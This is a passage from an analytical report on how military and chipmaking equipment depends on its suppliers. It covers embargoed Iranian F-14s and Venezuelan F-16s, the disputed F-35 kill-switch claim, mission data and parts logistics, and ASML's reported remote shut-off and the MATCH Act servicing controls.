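By 1984, according to the CIA, Iran had nearly exhausted the parts it could strip from its own aircraft. It also bought parts on the grey market through brokers and front companies, but prices were high and supply was unreliable. In 1985 US authorities arrested eight people while investigating the theft of F-14 parts from the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk for delivery to Iran. In 1998 an Iranian-born American pleaded guilty to attempted smuggling and received a five-year sentence, and more arrests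 followed.

Another possible source was the Pentagon itself. When the US Navy retired its last F-14s in 2006, the Pentagon began sending tens of thousands of their parts to its surplus office, which holds public auctions. GAO found that in February 2007 this office sold the public about 1,400 items that the Pentagon had newly classed as controlled, because staff had not updated an automated list. The Pentagon had the retired aircraft torn apart instead of storing them in the desert, to keep their components from Iran and so, in the model's terms, to keep λ high.

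Local manufacture helped less. In 1984 the CIA reported that a state-owned company, Iran Aircraft Industries, had been trying without much success to make engine parts for the F-4, an older American fighter. More than two decades later, a US customs official told CBS News that Iran could produce only about 15 percent of F-14 parts. Repair and substitution seem to have helped more than local manufacture. Nadimi notes that Iranian engineers adapted the American Hawk, a ground-launched missile, for use by aircraft.

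Iran also lost the use of some missiles and radar functions long before it lost the aircraft. By 1984 few of its Phoenix missiles worked, because of poor storage, poor maintenance and missing parts. Air & Space Magazine reports that a lack of thermal batteries ended their use in 1986, although Nadimi says Iran had fired almost all of the missiles. The War Zone reports that some F-14s had fully working radars while others had reduced capabilities. When the number of operational aircraft rose slightly in late 1983, the CIA suggested that Iran had become better at cannibalising aircraft for parts or was flying more aircraft with broken subsystems.

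The remaining F-14s still had some military use. Iran kept them mainly for defending important sites such as its oil terminal at Khark Island, and flew them sparingly. Pilots told Air & Space Magazine that one or two could make a formation of Iraqi fighters turn back, but the CIA judged that Iran's air force as a whole could not prevent Iraqi attacks on ships or cities. Neither account is evidence that Iran could have used the F-14s for a sustained offensive.

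Enemy attacks may have ended Iran's F-14 fleet before a lack of parts did. Israel struck the F-14 base at Isfahan in March 2026. The War Zone counted at least two and probably three destroyed F-14s in satellite images, while The Space Review's *The last days of the Persian Cats* reports at least eight. Cooper thinks some of the targets Israel displayed were wooden decoys.

### Venezuela's F-16s after 2006

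Venezuela bought 24 F-16s from the United States while the two countries were on good terms, and received them between 1983 and 1985. The War Zone's *The Unlikely Saga Of Venezuela’s F-16s* lists 16 single-seat and eight two-seat aircraft, while Zona Militar, a defence news outlet, lists 18 and six. In 1997 Washington approved new engines for the remaining 22. Relations collapsed after Hugo Chávez became president in 1999, and the upgrade never happened.

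On 15 May 2006 the United States suspended arms sales to Venezuela, along with retransfers of American arms from other countries. In 2004, only six of Venezuela's 21 remaining F-16s had been fully mission capable, according to *Venezuela F-16 Peace Delta*, a page on the reference site GlobalSecurity. Most of the fall in availability therefore came before the formal embargo. An informal embargo may have contributed, since FlightGlobal reported Venezuelan complaints that the United States was blocking spare parts.

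Recent estimates suggest that a few F-16s remain active. FlightGlobal's count for late 2024, cited by The War Zone, was four. Zona Militar puts the number at barely half a dozen. It reports that three took part in an exercise in March 2024 and that F-16s flew close to a US destroyer on two days in September 2025. Breaking Defense (2026) cites the *Military Balance*, an annual survey that lists two squadrons of F-16s, but adds that it is unclear how many can fly. A list of squadrons describes how an air force is organised, so it is weak evidence of how many aircraft are available.

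If the six aircraft working in 2004 were still working when the embargo began, and their number then declined as in the illustrative example, fewer than one would have been left by the end of 2009. The number actually fell from six to somewhere between three and six, a decline of at most about 0.3 percent a month. This is close to Iran's long-run rate, but the starting and ending counts measure different things. An "active" aircraft may be far from fully mission capable, and Zona Militar reports speculation that many systems on the surviving F-16s no longer work.

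Venezuela had help with its F-16s that was mostly unavailable for Iran's F-14s. Many countries fly the F-16, so several foreign firms can service it. Before the embargo, the Belgian company Sabca had done structural work on Venezuela's aircraft, and Samsung of South Korea had overhauled their engines. Israel supplied the Python 4 missile and a targeting pod. Venezuela also bought critical parts on the black market and probably cannibalised some aircraft.

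Breaking Defense attributes the shortage of parts to Venezuela's economic crisis as well as to sanctions. Zona Militar suggests that the country's newer Russian Su-30 fighters may be even less available than its F-16s, although Washington did not supply them. If so, poverty and poor maintenance would explain much of what looks like the effect of the embargo.

Relations with the United States have since improved. *First direct US-Venezuela flight in 7 years lands in Caracas* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that Washington reopened its embassy after the seizure of President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. If parts sales resumed, the results would show how much of a neglected fleet an owner can recover.

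### What shortens endurance

A complex machine has more parts that must all work. If a machine needs 50 independent parts and each is available 99 percent of the time, the whole machine is available about 60 percent of the time. With 100 such parts, it is available about 37 percent of the time. Complex machines also deteriorate when idle. In 1980 the CIA warned that disuse would damage the F-14's sophisticated subsystems.

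The Iranian figures support this only in part. When the war began, the CIA estimated that 40 percent of F-14s were operational, compared with 50 percent of F-4s and 60 percent of F-5s, which were simpler. By July 1984 the F-5 had fallen furthest, to about 25 percent, while the F-14 was at about 21 percent and the F-4 at 44 percent. Combat also affected these percentages, as Iran had lost about 90 F-5s in the war and six F-14s. The CIA's counts for the F-5 could also be wrong by about ten aircraft either way.

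There is clearer evidence that dependence on a single source matters. In 1984 Iran found it "almost impossible" to get F-14 parts because only the United States had them, but it could buy parts for its Boeing 707s and 747s by registering the aircraft as civilian. Most of its military transport aircraft were still serviceable, although they had also seen much less combat. Tyres and seats were the easiest items to buy.

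A shortage of parts unique to an aircraft can ground a fleet, even if those parts are a small share of the total and the owner can buy general hardware anywhere. Of 76,000 F-14 parts that the Pentagon held, about 10,000 were unique to the aircraft and 60 percent were general hardware such as nuts and bolts, according to China Daily's *Iran gets army gear in Pentagon sale* (2007).

Sealed components prevent local repair. Iran brought in about 120 foreign technicians, who carried out or supervised its most difficult maintenance. One pilot told Air & Space Magazine that Iran had used parts stolen from the US Navy to repair 16 Phoenix missiles that departing American technicians had sabotaged. Technicians can do such work only on equipment they can open, test and understand. If an F-35 operator that has to send sealed boxes abroad for repair lost that service, it would need a replacement for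 each one that failed.

Dependence on live data changes the model most. Iran's F-14s and Venezuela's F-16s could fly without contact with their makers, so these fleets probably overstate how long newer equipment would last. For equipment that needs fresh data, τ is how long the last delivery remains useful. An owner can store engines for years but cannot store data on enemy radars that do not exist yet. An expiring licence is stricter still, because availability falls to zero on the expiry date regardless of the owner's stocks.

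## The F-35: the kill-switch claim, logistics software and mission data

The F-35 has most of the features that shorten the time a weapon can operate without its supplier's support: a single source of parts, sealed components and a need for fresh data. The public argument of March 2025 began with a simpler claim, that Washington could ground the jets by command.

### What the Hensoldt spokesman claimed

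Joachim Schranzhofer, head of communications at the German defence electronics company Hensoldt, told the newspaper Bild that the F-35's kill switch was "more than just a rumor", according to SOFX's *Europe urged to reconsider F-35 purchase from US over kill switch fears*. He added that it would be much easier to ground the plane through its mission planning system. *Can the US turn off European weapons?* (2025) interpreted this to mean that the United States could block access to software it still controls. The remark caused alarm in Berlin because Germany had ordered 35 F-35As in 2022.

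Schranzhofer offered no evidence for the hidden switch. He was a spokesman, not an engineer, and Hensoldt supplies radars for the Eurofighter, a European competitor of the F-35. No demonstration, inspection or admission has since supported his claim.

The dependence he describes in mission planning is real, but he probably exaggerates its effect. The Aviationist's *The F-35 'Kill Switch'* (2025) concluded that the jets would remain flyable even if the United States cut access to their logistics systems or withheld spare parts. An air force might still keep its jets at home, because enemy air defences can more easily find a pilot who lacks current planning data.

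### What the replies rule out

Governments and the manufacturer responded to the claim within days. TWZ collected the first replies. Dazio and Copp (2025) reported the replies of 18 March in *Trump’s trade war could claim a new victim*, and Ukrinform reported the German defence minister's view in *Pistorius rules out possibility of US 'kill switch' for F-35 jets*.

| Who replied | What they said | What this leaves open |
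|---|---|---|
| Gen. Frederik Vansina, Belgian chief of defence, 5 March | "We have no indication that this is possible" | Anything Belgium had not found |
| Swiss defence ministry, 7 March | Nobody can remotely control or block the jets, and Switzerland needs no consent to use them in its own defence | How the ministry knew; the supply of parts and mission data |
| Lockheed Martin, 8 and 18 March | Pointed to the Belgian and Swiss statements, then said it delivers all the infrastructure and data that customers need to sustain the jets | Whether the US government could order it to stop |
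| The Pentagon's F-35 programme office, 18 March | "There is no kill switch" | Later software, and a change of policy on support |
| Boris Pistorius, German defence minister | Ruled out a kill switch or a halt to updates, because either would end US arms exports | Whether the capability exists |

These replies are less independent of one another than they look. Lockheed Martin cited two customers, and neither described a test of its own. Switzerland could not have run one because it was still waiting for its first aircraft.

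The Swiss ministry nevertheless gave the most detailed answer. DDPS's *Switzerland Can Use the F-35A Independently* denied both a remote shut-off and any American veto over Swiss use in self-defence. It also said that Switzerland decides whether to upgrade its American AMRAAM air-to-air missiles, that the missiles work without the upgrade, and that an American team travels to Switzerland to do the work with Swiss staff. Those terms put an owner in a strong position, but the ministry did not mention the F-35's mission data files, let alone claim the same terms for them. It conceded that complete independence would require developing the weapons in Switzerland.

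The programme office's denial is the most authoritative because the office runs the programme for every operator. But when TWZ asked about US procedures for disconnecting a country, the office replied that the programme works under "well-established agreements", which did not answer the question. A promise of full support is also a statement of policy, which a government can change.

The Pentagon's own testing has not established that nobody can block the jet. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees the testing of US weapons, reported that the programme completed only three of nine planned cybersecurity tests in fiscal year 2025, and that those three found further weaknesses. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, testers have had to use permanently grounded aircraft, and more realistic tests are still needed. These findings are not evidence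 of a kill switch. Such weaknesses are usually accidental, and an enemy could exploit them as easily as the seller could.

Pistorius's argument about motive is strongest against an open shutdown, which every other customer would see. It is weaker against slow deliveries, which a supplier can blame on production trouble. Washington also removed Turkey from the programme in 2019 without destroying the market for the F-35. But Turkey had not yet taken the jets home, so the case doesn't show how customers would react if the United States disabled a fleet in service.

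### The Dutch "jailbreak" remark

In February 2026 a radio interviewer asked Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, whether European forces could alter the F-35's software without American consent if they lost the United States as an ally. He replied, "Just like your iPhone, you can jailbreak an F-35," and declined to say more. Jailbreaking a device means removing the maker's limits on what software it will run.

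Tuinman gave no evidence, and Thubron (2026), in *Dutch defense chief claims F-35 could be "jailbroken like an iPhone"*, noted that nobody seemed to agree with him. Ken Munro of the British security company Pen Test Partners said that independent researchers cannot buy an F-35 to study, so any weakness in it is unlikely to become public. They also lack the commercial motive of people who break into phones. Munro's comments explain why outsiders cannot check the claim, but they don't rule out a government with its own jets, engineers and classified documents jailbreaking the jet.

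Tuinman also argued that the Americans depend on Europe because the British make the F-35's Rolls-Royce engines. The American company Pratt & Whitney supplies the engines for all versions, though British companies make other important parts. He argued more plausibly that an F-35 without updates would still be better than other fighters, at least for a time.

If the Dutch could alter the software, they might be able to load their own mission data, but they would still need parts from the shared pool. Thubron expects that a jailbreak would probably end future upgrades for foreign air forces. It would therefore make sense mainly for a country that had already lost American support.

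### What ALIS does, and how far ODIN has got

ALIS, the F-35's logistics and maintenance information system, is a network of servers and programs at three levels: the squadron, the country and the whole enterprise. Governments own some of it and contractors own the rest. DOT&E (2024) describes its work at the squadron, where staff use it for nearly everything they do on the ground:

- Before a flight, they prepare the sortie on it and load the mission data.
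- After a flight, it processes data from the aircraft to identify faults and to track how much life remains in critical components, especially in the engine.
- It calculates how visible the jet has become to radar from the record of damage and repairs to its surface.
- Maintainers use it to schedule work, record repairs and order parts.

Many of these programs work fully only while the three levels exchange data. A squadron that lost its connection would keep its own servers and records but lose the supply side of the system and whatever the country and enterprise levels normally send.

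ODIN, the replacement, has advanced further in hardware than in software. The F-35 Joint Program Office (2022) announced that crews had installed the first 14 sets of new equipment between July 2021 and January 2022, replacing the oldest unclassified ALIS servers in the field. The new kit weighs about 140 pounds and fits in two cases the size of hand luggage, while an old server can weigh more than 800 pounds, according to Military Aerospace's *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software for F-35*. The lighter kit makes it easier to move a squadron. In early 2024, however, the new computers were still running ALIS software, and the programme expected to finish replacing the squadron servers in 2025. In its report for fiscal year 2025, DOT&E still described ALIS as the system that tracks maintenance and asked the programme to fix its security weaknesses before moving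 the software to ODIN.

ODIN may not reduce dependence much even when it is complete. The Aviationist reports that it is meant to be less centralised, in response to foreign customers' worries about sharing data with the American manufacturer. But DOT&E notes that it keeps the same three levels, with different functions at each.

Neither system appears to connect to the flight controls. The Aviationist states that neither connects to the F-35's operational controls, and that the known failings of ALIS concern maintenance and data. The nearest exception is a rugged laptop that maintainers must physically plug into a parked aircraft. DOT&E explains that it can read fuel and oil levels and operate some aircraft functions for maintenance, but it does not have the full set of ALIS programs.

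ALIS carries data into the aircraft before each sortie, so it meets the first condition for remote disablement, a channel. The Americans who run the central system probably have the technical authority to send data that the jet accepts as genuine. However, there is no public evidence that anything sent by this route can stop the aircraft from flying. TWZ has warned that attackers could use the network to feed in bad information or disrupt operations, and considered whether the United States could do the same. It noted that this would breach contracts and might endanger the rest of the fleet. Several countries have built firewalls that at least partly protect their own data within the network.

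From 14 to 25 August 2023, a US test team flew and maintained F-35As with the squadron's ALIS equipment offline. DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, called the scope limited and said the test covered only part of a unit's ability to work without the supporting network. The twelve-day test is the longest formal trial on the public record, and it was not designed to find when operations would stop.

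### How mission data files are made

The F-35's software compares what its sensors detect with the library of threats in its mission data file, which lets it identify a target while giving off few signals of its own. The planning system also uses the threat models to draw the "blue line", the route on which enemy defences are least likely to detect the aircraft. The Swiss ministry was right that the jet processes its sensor data on board, but what it can recognise depends on the library.

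Specialists collect intelligence on emitters, program a mission data file, test it and send it to the operator's squadrons, which load it through ALIS or ODIN. After a mission, the squadron downloads what the sensors recorded, and pilots review their recordings and report how well the file performed. The specialists use the sensor data and the pilots' reports to improve the next version.

The main programming and testing of mission data for foreign operators take place in the United States. The US Air Force unit responsible, the F-35 Partner Support Complex, serves 11 countries, including the United Kingdom, Japan, Norway and Poland. The Australian, Canadian and British laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida has a team of about 90, according to the defence writer Bill Sweetman, quoted in The Aviationist. US security rules reserve certain functions for American citizens. Italy's air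 force had produced its first mission data file for the Italian fleet by December 2022, so some allied staff have the skills, but they still rely on American facilities and need American permission to test.

If deliveries stopped, the last mission data file would keep working, but it would become less useful as opponents changed their equipment. In peacetime that might take a long time. During a conflict, a file could lose much of its value within weeks. Sweetman describes wartime updates as "rapid and frequent", since each side learns from the other and adjusts its radars.

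Experts disagree about how serious this is. Winslow Wheeler, who worked on defence for members of the US Congress for three decades, told Dazio and Copp that delayed updates could make a jet or a whole fleet inoperable. The Aviationist compares the F-35 to a phone that no longer receives updates, which still makes calls but gradually becomes unable to run anything new. The phone comparison fits the evidence better, because no source describes a missing update stopping the engine or the flight computer. Wheeler's conclusion may still hold for some missions. An air force that needs the F-35 to get through modern air defences cannot use it for that once it stops trusting the data, even if every jet can take off.

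Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that the dependence is real. But he argued that mission data "isn't your main problem" for the many European forces that also rely on the United States for targeting, long-range communications, surveillance and munitions. That is a good argument against trying to solve the problem by changing aircraft alone, but it doesn't make the mission data more secure.

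### Parts, repairs and availability

The F-35 fleet has trouble getting enough parts even with its makers' full support. The full mission capable rate, the share of US F-35s able to perform all their missions, fell from 38 percent in fiscal year 2021 to 25 percent in 2025, according to GAO. The share able to perform at least one mission fell from 67 to 44 percent, and was about 55 percent in March 2023.

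These percentages fell partly because the fleet grew from about 450 aircraft to more than 800 over the same years. The number able to fly at least one mission rose slightly, from roughly 300 to 350. GAO found that supply performance had generally stagnated or worsened since 2020, so the increase came from the extra aircraft, not better support.

Britain has had similar trouble. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, reported in *The UK's F-35 Capability* (2025) that the British fleet's mission capable rate in 2024 was about half of the Ministry of Defence's target, and its full mission capable rate was about a third of the target. The auditors blamed a shortage of engineers as well as a lack of parts in the global pool, so Britain would still have many jets on the ground even if it secured its own supply of parts.

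The programme office has traced the parts shortage to years of underestimating the fleet's needs. Its officials told GAO that maintainers would wait until parts ran out before ordering more. An operator cut off from such a system would probably start with small stocks, so the decline in the endurance model would begin early.

Missing technical data makes local repair harder. Pratt & Whitney holds some of the rights to the engine data, and Lockheed Martin holds some of the rights to data for most of the rest of the jet. In 2023, programme officials told GAO that the cost of buying data and long negotiations with suppliers had stopped many planned maintenance projects before they began. The Pentagon is the largest customer and on good terms with the makers, yet it struggles to buy repair instructions, so a foreign government that has fallen out with Washington is unlikely to obtain them.

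The planned remedy aims for a mission capable rate of 80 percent by 2030. The programme office estimates that this will require the US services to spend about $13.7 billion more than planned through fiscal year 2031, and officials expect performance to get worse before it improves. If the remedy works, the pool of spare parts will be better stocked, but operators will depend on it just as much.

### What a cut-off state would lose, and when

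No public source estimates in months how long an F-35 fleet would last without support. Published forecasts use words such as "quickly", so any timetable combines a few documented facts with much inference.

In the first days, the state would stop receiving new mission data, and its orders for parts would go unanswered. TWZ adds that Washington might block other services, including satellite communications, which would leave the jets less able to share information beyond the horizon. The jets should keep flying on the last data loaded. This is an inference from the absence of any known link to the flight controls. The twelve-day trial gives it some support, though the crews were American and could call on the rest of the system once the trial ended.

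Over the following months, parts would become the limit, and TWZ expects any jets that the state kept flying to have severely reduced capabilities. The current US contract, which covers a fleet that still receives deliveries, sets targets that let Lockheed Martin earn incentive fees when missing parts prevent between 24 and 38 percent of aircraft from performing all their missions. A cut-off fleet would start from a similar position but would receive no new parts, so the number of fully capable jets would probably fall first, followed by the number able to fly at all. The decline would be faster the more the state flew, and a war would use up parts and make mission data obsolete at the same time.

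Over several years, the losses would reach the systems that are hardest to replace. The stealth coating needs special facilities, engines need a major service in the middle of their lives, and US maintainers already cannot deal with corrosion when they lack the makers' data. Smugglers kept Iran's F-14s supplied with some parts, but TWZ thinks smuggling F-35 parts would be extremely difficult or impossible, because even the smallest components have very fine tolerances. That judgement is plausible but untested. Hundreds more F-35s will be in service by then, so there will be more parts in circulation that someone could steal or sell.

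Losing upgrades to the aircraft's own software might have mattered less between 2022 and 2025 than the public debate suggests. The US services received no new combat software in fiscal year 2025. According to DOT&E, the latest version in the field dated from May 2022, and its successor, due in March 2023, was still in testing more than two years later. A state cut off in 2022 would therefore have missed little new combat software by the end of 2025.

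Owners of the newest jets would be worse off. These jets have an upgraded set of computers, called Technology Refresh 3, and the programme began delivering them with software that lacked some combat functions. DOT&E reported that none of the jets delivered to the US services by then was combat-capable. A foreign operator that lost support at that stage could be left with new aircraft that had never worked as intended.

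### Why one user is hard to single out

F-35 parts go into a shared system, so suppliers have so far found it harder to cut off one operator than this dependence might suggest. The best evidence comes from attempts to keep British and Dutch parts from Israel.

In September 2024 the British government suspended about 30 of some 350 licences for arms exports to Israel because it had concluded there was a clear risk that Israel might use the items in serious violations of international humanitarian law. It exempted F-35 parts, except those going directly to Israel. British firms make about 15 percent of each F-35 by value, and their parts go to shared production lines and the global pool, where the exporter cannot tell which country will receive them. Ministers argued that the other partners would not all agree to exclude Israel, so Britain had to keep supplying everyone or stop supplying the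 programme, and that stopping would have harmed international security.

Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exemption in the High Court in London, which dismissed the claim on 30 June 2025. The court held that whether Britain should withdraw from a defence programme that ministers considered vital was a political question for the government, which answers to Parliament, not for judges. It did not rule on whether Israel had broken the law. The case is evidence of how the British government understood the pool, but ministers had a reason to present it as indivisible, because that was their justification for continuing to supply it.

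The Dutch case shows that a government can sometimes stop shipments to one user. Some F-35 parts from a regional warehouse at Woensdrecht, in the Netherlands, went to Israel. Oxfam Novib and two other Dutch organisations sued the state, and in February 2024 the Court of Appeal in The Hague gave it seven days to stop exporting F-35 parts to Israel. The government could comply because warehouse staff knew where each shipment was going.

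The order did not stop Dutch parts from going to other countries, including the United States, and in July 2024 a court refused to make the state prevent those parts from ending up in Israel. Israel kept flying its F-35s in combat. In October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court held that the appeal judges had gone too far in deciding the matter themselves. It gave the government six weeks to reassess the export licence and left the ban in force in the meantime.

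A country's ability to cut off a particular user therefore depends on its place in the supply chain. A government that licenses factories can stop production of a part, which affects every user. A government that controls a warehouse can refuse to ship to a particular destination, though other warehouses may fill the order. The United States is in a stronger position than either because it owns the uninstalled parts and its programme office oversees the rules that decide who receives them. Revising those rules is part of the current reform plan.

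Even the United States would face practical obstacles to withholding parts from one F-35 operator. According to GAO, the Defense Department has no records showing how many F-35 parts it has bought or where they all are. That would make it hard to withhold them precisely, and some might still reach the target through another operator. The partners have also agreed nearly 100 rules on sharing costs, and any departure from them requires the consent of every affected participant. Some partners make parts that the United States needs, so they could retaliate.

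The Pentagon plans to move the management of F-35 parts from the contractors to the US Air Force and Navy between December 2028 and December 2029, after it completes an inventory. Officials say the purpose is to buy parts earlier and more cheaply. The move would also give the US government better records of the parts pool and more direct control over it.

Mission data would be easier to withhold from one country. Each file is produced in the United States for a particular operator, which pays for it, so a delay would not affect the other partners. Delaying a file would probably be the simplest way for the United States to put pressure on a single F-35 customer, though there is no public evidence that it has ever done so.

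### Israel's terms and Britain's refused laboratory

Israel negotiated terms that reduce this dependence. TWZ reports that Israel is the only operator allowed to fly its jets outside the ALIS and ODIN network, install its own software on them and do the most demanding maintenance itself. Its version, the F-35I, has a dedicated test aircraft.

This arrangement does not make Israel completely independent, because it still has to obtain parts from abroad, though it seems to have additional sources. The US Air Force also lists Israel among the countries for which the Partner Support Complex provides mission data, and says in the same passage that these countries may not conduct independent testing outside the continental United States. Either the Air Force's general description omits Israel's exception or Israel uses the American centre for some of its work. In both cases, Israel has more control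 over its software than over its supply of parts.

Britain, the only foreign partner to join the programme at the highest level, originally wanted its own laboratory to reprogram mission data. According to Sweetman, quoted by TWZ, it renewed the request formally in 2006 and the United States gave its final refusal in 2009. He says Washington judged that the partners were already committed to the jet and would assume that the United States would always act in good faith.

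Sweetman's account of the American reasoning comes from one experienced journalist, not a published decision. If he is right, Washington could refuse because Britain had already invested too much to leave. Israel's terms also show that the aircraft does not technically require central control of software and heavy maintenance. The United States can relax that control for a customer, and a buyer has the best chance of getting this before it commits to buy.

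## ASML: the reported remote shut-off and the dependence on servicing

The report of a remote shut-off in ASML's lithography machines is better sourced than the claim of a kill switch in the F-35, though all its sources are anonymous. It concerns a buyer in Taiwan that would probably want the machines to stop if China invaded. Most of the wider dispute over ASML is about whether China's chip factories could keep their machines running if the company's engineers stopped coming.

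### What Bloomberg reported in May 2024

On 21 May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest buyer of EUV machines, have ways to disable the world's most advanced chipmaking machines if China invades Taiwan. TechCentral republished the full story, and Bloomberg Law published its opening as *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024).

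The reporters relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Two said that US officials had privately raised the threat of an attack on Taiwan with Dutch and Taiwanese counterparts. Two others said that the Dutch government had discussed the threat with ASML, and that the company had reassured officials about its ability to disable the machines remotely. The Netherlands had also run simulations of an invasion.

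The reported shut-off applies to EUV machines. ASML had shipped more than 200 of these at the time, none to China. The sources linked the shut-off to the regular servicing and updates that an EUV machine needs, and said it would act as a kill switch. They gave no technical details.

Spokespeople for ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. The White House National Security Council and the US defence and commerce departments did not reply. The nearest thing to a public statement came from TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, who had told CNN that an invasion would leave the company's factory "non-operable". He didn't say how, so he could have meant that somebody would switch the factory off or that it would lose its foreign suppliers.

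Later headlines went a little further than Bloomberg's story. The South China Morning Post's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment* attributes the remote ability to both companies, but Bloomberg attributed it only to ASML and said that TSMC has "ways" to disable the machines. TSMC's staff work beside the machines and would not need a remote command.

Two anonymous sources described an admission ASML had made to a government, which is stronger evidence than a rumour about the technology. However, ASML had a reason to reassure officials who were worried about its machines, and may have presented a limited ability as a complete one.

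### What a remote shut-off could be

Judging from how other equipment works, the reported shut-off could take several forms. ASML might send a stop command over its remote diagnosis link, after which the machine would not restart without a second command. It might send an update that disables an essential function, such as control of the light source. The machine's software might also need a key that ASML renews periodically, as in offline licensing for AI chips, so that ASML could stop the machine by not renewing the key.

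An occupier could block a stop command by first cutting the factory's outside connections, and fighting might cut them anyway. An expiring key would still stop the machine without a connection, but only on its expiry date.

It is also unclear how much control the customer keeps. ASML offers some customers, including TSMC, joint service contracts under which they do part of the routine maintenance and can access their machines' systems. Such a customer might be able to disconnect the link or reverse a command. ASML says it cannot access its customers' proprietary data, which suggests some limits on its remote access but doesn't show whether it can stop a machine. Bloomberg did not report whether a shut-off would be reversible, whether anyone had tested one on a working machine, or who would give the order.

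TSMC would presumably consent to a shut-off aimed at an invader. That would make it more like the locking of the Ukrainian harvesters than a kill switch in an ally's fighter, because it would target someone who had seized the equipment. ASML could use the same channel against a customer, but the report contains no evidence that the company has planned to.

A remote shut-off might also add little to what ASML could do by withholding service. The same people told Bloomberg that EUV machines need such frequent upkeep that they quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. A remote command would mainly deny an occupier the chips it could make before the machines stopped working.

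### What servicing consists of

The broadest definition of servicing is in a U.S. House of Representatives bill, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act. The definition covers installation, calibration, repair, testing, diagnosis, software and firmware updates, training and troubleshooting, whether done in the factory or remotely, as well as sharing good maintenance practice.

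Calibration matters because a chip has dozens of layers, and the machine has to print each one precisely on top of the last. Engineers call the accuracy of this alignment *overlay*. On ASML's NXT:1980i, an immersion DUV machine, overlay between matched machines is 2.5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). The machine's sensors, lenses and moving tables drift with use, so engineers have to measure and correct the errors.

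An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, tens of thousands of times a second. Tin gradually dirties the mirror that collects the light, so engineers have to clean or replace it. Air would absorb the light, so it travels through a vacuum, which makes access harder. Engineers also have to wear special suits because a speck of dust can ruin a wafer.

An immersion DUV machine is simpler, with a laser as its direct light source and lenses in place of most of the mirrors. But its laser and optics also wear out, and faults in the layer of water that the light passes through can leave defects on the wafer. According to TrendForce's summary of a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, ASML's machines typically need maintenance by the company about every six months.

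A factory with trained staff can therefore do some of the cleaning and adjustment itself. It would have much more trouble replacing the light source, the optics or the software, for which it depends on ASML and ASML's suppliers.

### How controls on China reached servicing

The controls began with EUV machines, which China never received. In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of one to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The machine contained too little American content for Washington to block the sale itself. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece by amuse on X, recounts that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and that the Dutch saw an American intelligence assessment before the export licence lapsed.

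In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The rules also barred "US persons", including American citizens and permanent residents, from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence. American toolmakers withdrew staff from Chinese factories, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers there. This was the industry's first large withdrawal of support, but it showed little about how much Chinese factories depended on ASML, which could still send European and Chinese engineers. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, the rules had not closed the biggest gaps, even after later changes. American firms led in most other kinds of chipmaking equipment, so Washington had more direct power over those.

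Chinese factories then bought immersion machines in large numbers. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 percent in 2022 to about 40 percent in 2024. In September 2023 the Dutch began to require licences for the NXT:2000i and more capable models, which in practice kept them out of China. Washington asked ASML to cancel some shipments before the restrictions took full effect. Chinese buyers turned to the NXT:1980i. The Dutch extended the licence requirement to that model in September 2024, but could still approve individual sales.

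Dutch licensing also covers spare parts and software updates for controlled machines, so the Dutch government could already end much of ASML's support by refusing licences. The MATCH Act would give the US government a similar power over Dutch machines.

### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act in both houses of Congress on 2 April 2026. The bill would give the Netherlands, Japan and other countries that make chipmaking equipment a deadline to match US controls on China. If they missed it, the United States would extend its own controls to their machines. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes the restriction on servicing existing equipment as critical and notes that a president would need Congress to undo controls written into law.

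As introduced, the House bill would have covered all immersion DUV machines, however old or imprecise. It would also have required a licence for any servicing at "covered facilities", with a policy of denying applications. These facilities included advanced Chinese chip factories and any that Huawei had ever owned or controlled. The bill exempted existing foreign-owned factories in China and would have expired after five years.

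The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a narrower version on 22 April by 36 votes to 8. Freifeld reported for Reuters that it still required licences for servicing but dropped the policy of denial. Zhang (2026) reports in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* that the Senate version kept that policy.

| Version | Servicing at covered Chinese factories | Deadline for allies |
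|---|---|---|
| House bill as introduced | Licence needed; policy of denial | 150 days, plus up to 90 |
| House committee text | Licence needed; no policy of denial | 240 days |
| Senate text | Licence needed; policy of denial | 150 days, plus up to 90 |
| Compromise of December 2026 | US permission needed; no outright ban | Negotiation with allies first; length not yet public |

The Senate version also required officials to find, before imposing the controls, that diplomacy had failed and that further delay would harm national security. The bill's supporters wanted to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for more than half a century.

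Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose agreement negotiators needed, signed off in early December on including it. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that negotiators had also softened the servicing provisions, so that companies would need US permission rather than face a complete ban. As of 4 December 2026, Congress had neither published the final text nor passed the defence bill. Reports of the compromise therefore rely on unnamed people's accounts of private talks, and the wording could still change.

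A licence requirement without a policy of denial could be almost as strict as a ban or have almost no effect, depending on how officials use it. Trading Center's *ASML, l’Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act* notes that applicants may not get a licence, and that a long wait can also interrupt work. For a chip factory with a broken machine, a decision that takes three months could have the same effect as a refusal.

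### How many machines China has

Press reports give numbers from about 300 to 1,400 for ASML's machines in China. They mostly count different things.

The larger figure comes from Shen Bo, ASML's head in China. According to TechPowerUp, he said around late 2023 that about 1,400 DUV lithography and metrology machines were installed there. That total includes metrology machines, which only measure what lithography machines have printed, and older "dry" DUV machines, which print without the layer of water and are less useful for advanced chips.

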